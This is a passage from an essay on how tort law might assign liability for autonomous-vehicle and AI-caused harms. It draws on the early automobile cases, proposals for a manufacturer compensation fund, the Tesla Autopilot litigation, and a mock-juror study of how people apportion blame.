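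The lesson drawn from the car's arrival depends on where the history stops. In 1912, motor vehicles already outnumbered carriages in New York, and tort law seemed to have absorbed the car with little trouble. Drivers owed ordinary care, as they had in buggies. Four years later, in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, New York's highest court held that a carmaker could be liable for negligence to a user who had not bought directly from it. Courts had long refused such claims, following an 1842 English case about a stagecoach. Judge Cardozo wrote that precedents from the stagecoach era "do not fit the conditions of travel today".

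More changes followed once car ownership became common. By the end of the 1920s, half of American households had a car, but only 27% of the cars registered in 1929 had liability insurance. In 1932 a group of judges, lawyers and professors proposed a no-fault system modelled on workers' compensation. By 1976 more than two dozen states had adopted some form of no-fault insurance. No state has done so since, and several have repealed their plans. Pearl's account of the horse's disappearance largely ends before the law's biggest difficulties with cars began.

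The answer also depends on the defendant. For drivers, negligence remained the formal rule, although insurers often settle routine claims without looking closely at fault. The law changed much more for carmakers. Their history is probably more relevant, since autonomous vehicles are likely to move liability from drivers to manufacturers. But it does not clearly support Gifford's argument, because courts moved back towards negligence for design defects, the kind most likely to matter in driving software. Gifford also calls the products liability revolution "largely a faux revolution" outside manufacturing defects.

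Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a revolution. Gifford expects that manufacturers would pay without proof of fault, and he calls this change a revolution. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls Abraham and Rabin's plan for manufacturer liability "adaptive, but far from disruptive", because it applies existing ideas to a new product. That description could also fit Gifford's prediction, since states were already running no-fault workers' compensation systems in the 1910s.

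## Does the comparison hold for systems that learn from data?

A steam carriage did roughly what a person made it do. Much of the software in an autonomous vehicle uses machine learning, so its behaviour was learned from data rather than written out as rules. Such a car may misread a cyclist for a reason that no engineer chose or can easily find afterwards. If tort law works by tracing injuries to somebody's choices, the early automobile may be a poor guide to autonomous vehicles.

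### A car that people cannot read

Harry Surden, a law professor, and Mary-Anne Williams, a robotics researcher, made one version of this argument in *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (2016), focusing mainly on the people around the car. Pedestrians and drivers avoid many accidents by guessing what others are about to do, and they guess well because other people's minds work much like their own. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. It works badly on a self-driving car, which senses the road differently from a person and gives few outward signs of what it has noticed. Surden and Williams call this problem technological opacity.

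They argue that people have never had to share space with a machine that moves freely under a computer's control. Conventional cars, which people drive, and elevators, which stay in their shafts, are both fairly predictable, and tort law has tacitly relied on that. Reasonable care means care against foreseeable risks, and a pedestrian who ignores an obvious danger may lose some or all of the damages. If a driverless car slows down, then speeds up again after a pedestrian steps out, it is hard to say what the pedestrian should have foreseen.

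At the Attica bridge, Brown could at least signal to the men in the automobile, but a driverless car has nobody in it to signal to.

Still, the strain on the law is easy to exaggerate. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A company that trains a car on images can foresee that the car will sometimes misread a pedestrian. People may also get used to the cars, and manufacturers could add lights that show when a car is about to stop. Robertson's *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024) quotes Surden and Williams's suggestion that the tort system might indirectly push manufacturers towards more predictable designs.

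### A fund in place of lawsuits

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), the tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argue that judges and juries would struggle to compare "esoteric, algorithm-based design differences" between vehicles. A plaintiff might have to show that better software was available at the time, in a field that changes constantly, and the manufacturer might protect its code as a trade secret.

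They would keep the present system while conventional cars predominate, and ask the federal road safety agency to set performance standards for automated ones. Once highly automated vehicles made up 25% of all registered vehicles, Congress would introduce what they call manufacturer enterprise responsibility. Manufacturers would pay into a fund that would compensate anyone who suffered a bodily injury arising from the operation of a highly automated vehicle, and the victim would not have to prove a defect. The scheme would cap damages, override state law and replace other claims against the manufacturer for those injuries. Ordinary insurance would still cover property damage.

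A manufacturer that pays for every injury has a reason to add any safety feature that costs less than the injuries it prevents, and nobody has to work out why the software failed. Abraham and Rabin recommend this plan, which resembles the system that Gifford predicts.

The fund removes the question of defect, but somebody would still have to decide which accidents count, based on what caused them. Ellen Bublick points out in her Jotwell review that snow, road design, a failure in the network connecting vehicles, or thieves stripping valuable metal from a smart road could contribute to a crash.

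Ryan Calo, who also teaches tort law, objects in *Commuting to Mars* (2019) that nobody knows enough about the future of driving to settle on a scheme. He recalls that in the 1990s the US Department of Transportation expected roads to guide cars along virtual rails embedded in the highway. A demonstration in California in 1997 drew enormous press attention. Then better sensors and machine learning allowed cars to drive without help from the road. A scheme built around the design decisions of individual carmakers would have been of limited use on the highways the department expected.

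Calo did not expect the basic technology to change so dramatically again soon, but he did expect companies or cities to run fleets and fewer people to buy their own cars. Abraham and Rabin leave out property damage because they assume that owners will keep buying conventional insurance. Calo also objects to overriding state law because that would prevent states from experimenting. Workers' compensation, the apparent model for the fund, is itself a matter of state law.

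Events have partly supported Calo's objection, though it weakens the details of the plan more than its principle. Robertson notes that driverless taxis were carrying passengers in two American cities before any carmaker offered the public even a limited car that drives itself without constant supervision. This is a problem for the 25% threshold because a taxi covers far more miles than a private car, so driverless fleets could cause a large share of injuries while making up a small share of registrations. But the central idea, that the manufacturer pays without proof of a defect, may be easier to apply when the manufacturer also owns and runs the fleet.

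He also questions limiting the plan to cars. If their software is too complex for courts, so is the software in drones and surgical robots. His example is Toyota, a conventional car company whose vehicles reportedly accelerated without warning. Congress asked the Department of Transportation whether software was responsible, and the department had to turn to NASA, which took four months to clear the software.

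### How much existing law can absorb

A federal judge took a different approach to the same Toyota problem in 2013, letting the lawsuits go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, cites the ruling in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) as evidence that existing law can cope with machines that are hard to inspect. He argues that legislatures tend to panic about new technologies and write narrow rules that soon go out of date. He would rather let courts apply general principles case by case.

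One of Graham's examples is the elevator. In 1857 a New York department store installed a passenger elevator and later removed it because customers refused to ride it. When accidents led to lawsuits, courts mostly applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislatures added detailed rules, including a Minnesota law that required licensed elevator operators in cities of more than 50,000 people.

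Dickinson's comparison of several inventions is close to Graham's method, but he does not cite Graham in his history of elevators or his discussion of AI liability. Calo does not cite Graham either. Surden and Williams, and Abraham and Rabin, were likewise arguing about the technology rather than Graham's article, though they may cite it in footnotes. Dickinson's choice of the elevator is also questionable, because Surden and Williams use elevators as an example of a machine whose movements are easy to predict.

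Two cases that Calo mentions in a footnote support Dickinson better. In 1928 Washington's supreme court found that a county was not negligent for failing to build guardrails that could stop cars as well as horse-drawn carts. Forty years later, the same court let a jury decide whether a railway company was negligent in a similar accident, because materials had become stronger and cheaper. The court applied the standard of reasonable care in both cases, but the conduct it required had changed.

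Dickinson concedes that "traditional fault-finding tools falter" in some accidents. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hit another vehicle. The cause could be a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between several systems. An autonomous truck might drive into a traffic jam because its software mistook stopped cars for scenery, an error that nobody could trace to any single programming decision.

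He lists several ways for the law to respond. Courts could change nothing, leaving victims who cannot prove that anyone did wrong to rely on insurance. They could hold companies strictly liable for physical injuries that AI systems cause. They could apply *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness, unless the defendant shows otherwise. Or they could ask whether the system causes less harm than the average for all the people and machines doing the same task. Mihailis Diamantis proposed that standard, which partly resembles Abbott's reasonable computer.

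The list shows that judges would have existing law to work from. But the victim bears the loss under the first option, while the company bears it under strict liability. Existing law therefore does not yet settle who should pay, and Dickinson declines to choose. His disagreement with Abraham and Rabin may be less about who should pay than about who should decide. Dickinson would leave the decision to courts, but courts could not set up a national fund or collect payments from an entire industry.

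How much opacity matters also depends on the state. Robertson explains that in some states a plaintiff can rely on the "malfunction doctrine", under which a court may infer a defect from the way a product failed. Texas generally does not accept a malfunction alone as proof. In a 2022 case under Texas law, a patient claimed that a software or calibration failure in a pacemaker may have led to a cardiac arrest. A federal appeals court agreed that this did not adequately allege a manufacturing defect. An unexplained error in a car's software could therefore support a claim in one state but not in another.

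### When a person is supposed to be watching

Courts already face some of these questions in cases about driver-assistance systems. Cassandra Burke Robertson, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, disputes the carmakers' position that the driver is fully responsible because the driver must always supervise the system. She thinks manufacturers should share liability and expects that they will under existing law.

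Robertson's main reason is that people supervise machines badly. In 2013 Google let some employees commute in cars with a highway driving system it was developing, and cameras recorded what they did. One worked on a laptop, another put on makeup, and a third slept for 27 minutes while the car travelled at 60 miles an hour. Google abandoned the product and concentrated on cars that need no driver. Robertson therefore wants courts to judge the driver and the car as a single system. A design might then be defective because it depends on people paying attention for longer than they can, even if the software works as intended.

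Marketing makes the problem worse. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", even though it instructed owners to stay alert. A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had staged the video and that drivers had taken control several times during filming.

Even so, Robertson expects manufacturers to have some success in blaming drivers. In most states a jury divides responsibility among those at fault, and jurors recognise careless driving, such as speeding or playing with a phone, more easily than a flaw in software. Graham had given a similar explanation of why people blamed early motorists, though Robertson does not cite him.

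She also identifies crashes that might leave nobody liable. Walter Huang died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, steered into a concrete barrier at 71 miles an hour. The software plainly failed to interpret the road correctly, but it may not have departed from its design, and a better design may not have existed yet. A jury could have found Tesla's warnings either adequate or inadequate. Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, shortly before the trial.

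A jury did decide *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he reached for a phone he had dropped. His car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle with her boyfriend, and badly injured him. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict fits Robertson's prediction of shared liability, but it does not bind later juries.

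These cases may be the frightened horses of autonomous driving, the atypical early disputes that Graham warned about. Robertson does not make this comparison, which is only an inference. It is somewhat persuasive because the disputes depend on whether a person was watching and what the manufacturer had led that person to believe, and neither question arises when an empty taxi hits somebody. Judges who had spent years dividing fault between distracted drivers and carmakers might keep looking for a careless human even when the car had no driver.

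There are also reasons to doubt the comparison. Robertson expects partly automated cars to be around for years or even decades, and shared control could be the normal case throughout that time. Graham was also concerned with early rules that last, and the horse cases produced fixed rules that judges applied to later motorists. But *Huang* ended in a settlement and *Benavides* in a jury verdict, neither of which creates a rule for other courts. An appeals court's opinion could have a more lasting effect.

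### Where jurors put the blame

People sometimes blame the machine itself, although in law an AI system is not a person and cannot be at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) reported an experiment on how people assign blame. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors and gave each of them two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, which produces text, images or actions on request. The stories concerned a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The study does not discuss Graham or involve vehicles, but it bears on whether people look for a human to blame when a machine-learning system goes wrong.

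The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Three participants gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript but then moved the system's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
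|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | — |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | — |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | — |

The first of these participants gave the whole 15% to the company. The second kept the proportions among the remaining parties the same. The third reduced the company's share and put more fault on the victim and the user.

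Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. They and a few others gave 97 answers that blamed it. In 71 of those answers, or 73%, the victim or the user received noticeably more fault once the system was excluded. Some increase would occur even if people only scaled up the other shares in proportion. Measured against that baseline, fault shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

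One weakness in these figures is that the researchers deliberately gave the company no part in causing the harm in two of the stories, so participants had good reason not to blame it. However, participants blamed the AI system much more often in the other two stories. A bigger weakness is that every participant learned that the system could not be at fault. Without a comparison group that answered twice but never learned this, the study cannot show how much of the change was ordinary inconsistency.

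Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors change their findings when they know the financial consequences. Some participants learned about rules with a threshold, such as one that denies a victim any compensation at 50% fault, and saw the resulting payments on screen. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned about rules without one. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, and gave nearly the same explanation as before.

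The researchers propose that when a company and a user have both been careless with generative AI, the victim should be able to collect full compensation from either one. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment put more fault on the taxi company when the taxi drove itself, which seems to point the other way. But those judges could blame only the company or the pedestrian. The mock jurors could also blame a user, much as the Miami jury could blame a driver. A passenger in a driverless taxi is a much less obvious person to blame, so companies may get more of the blame as human drivers disappear.
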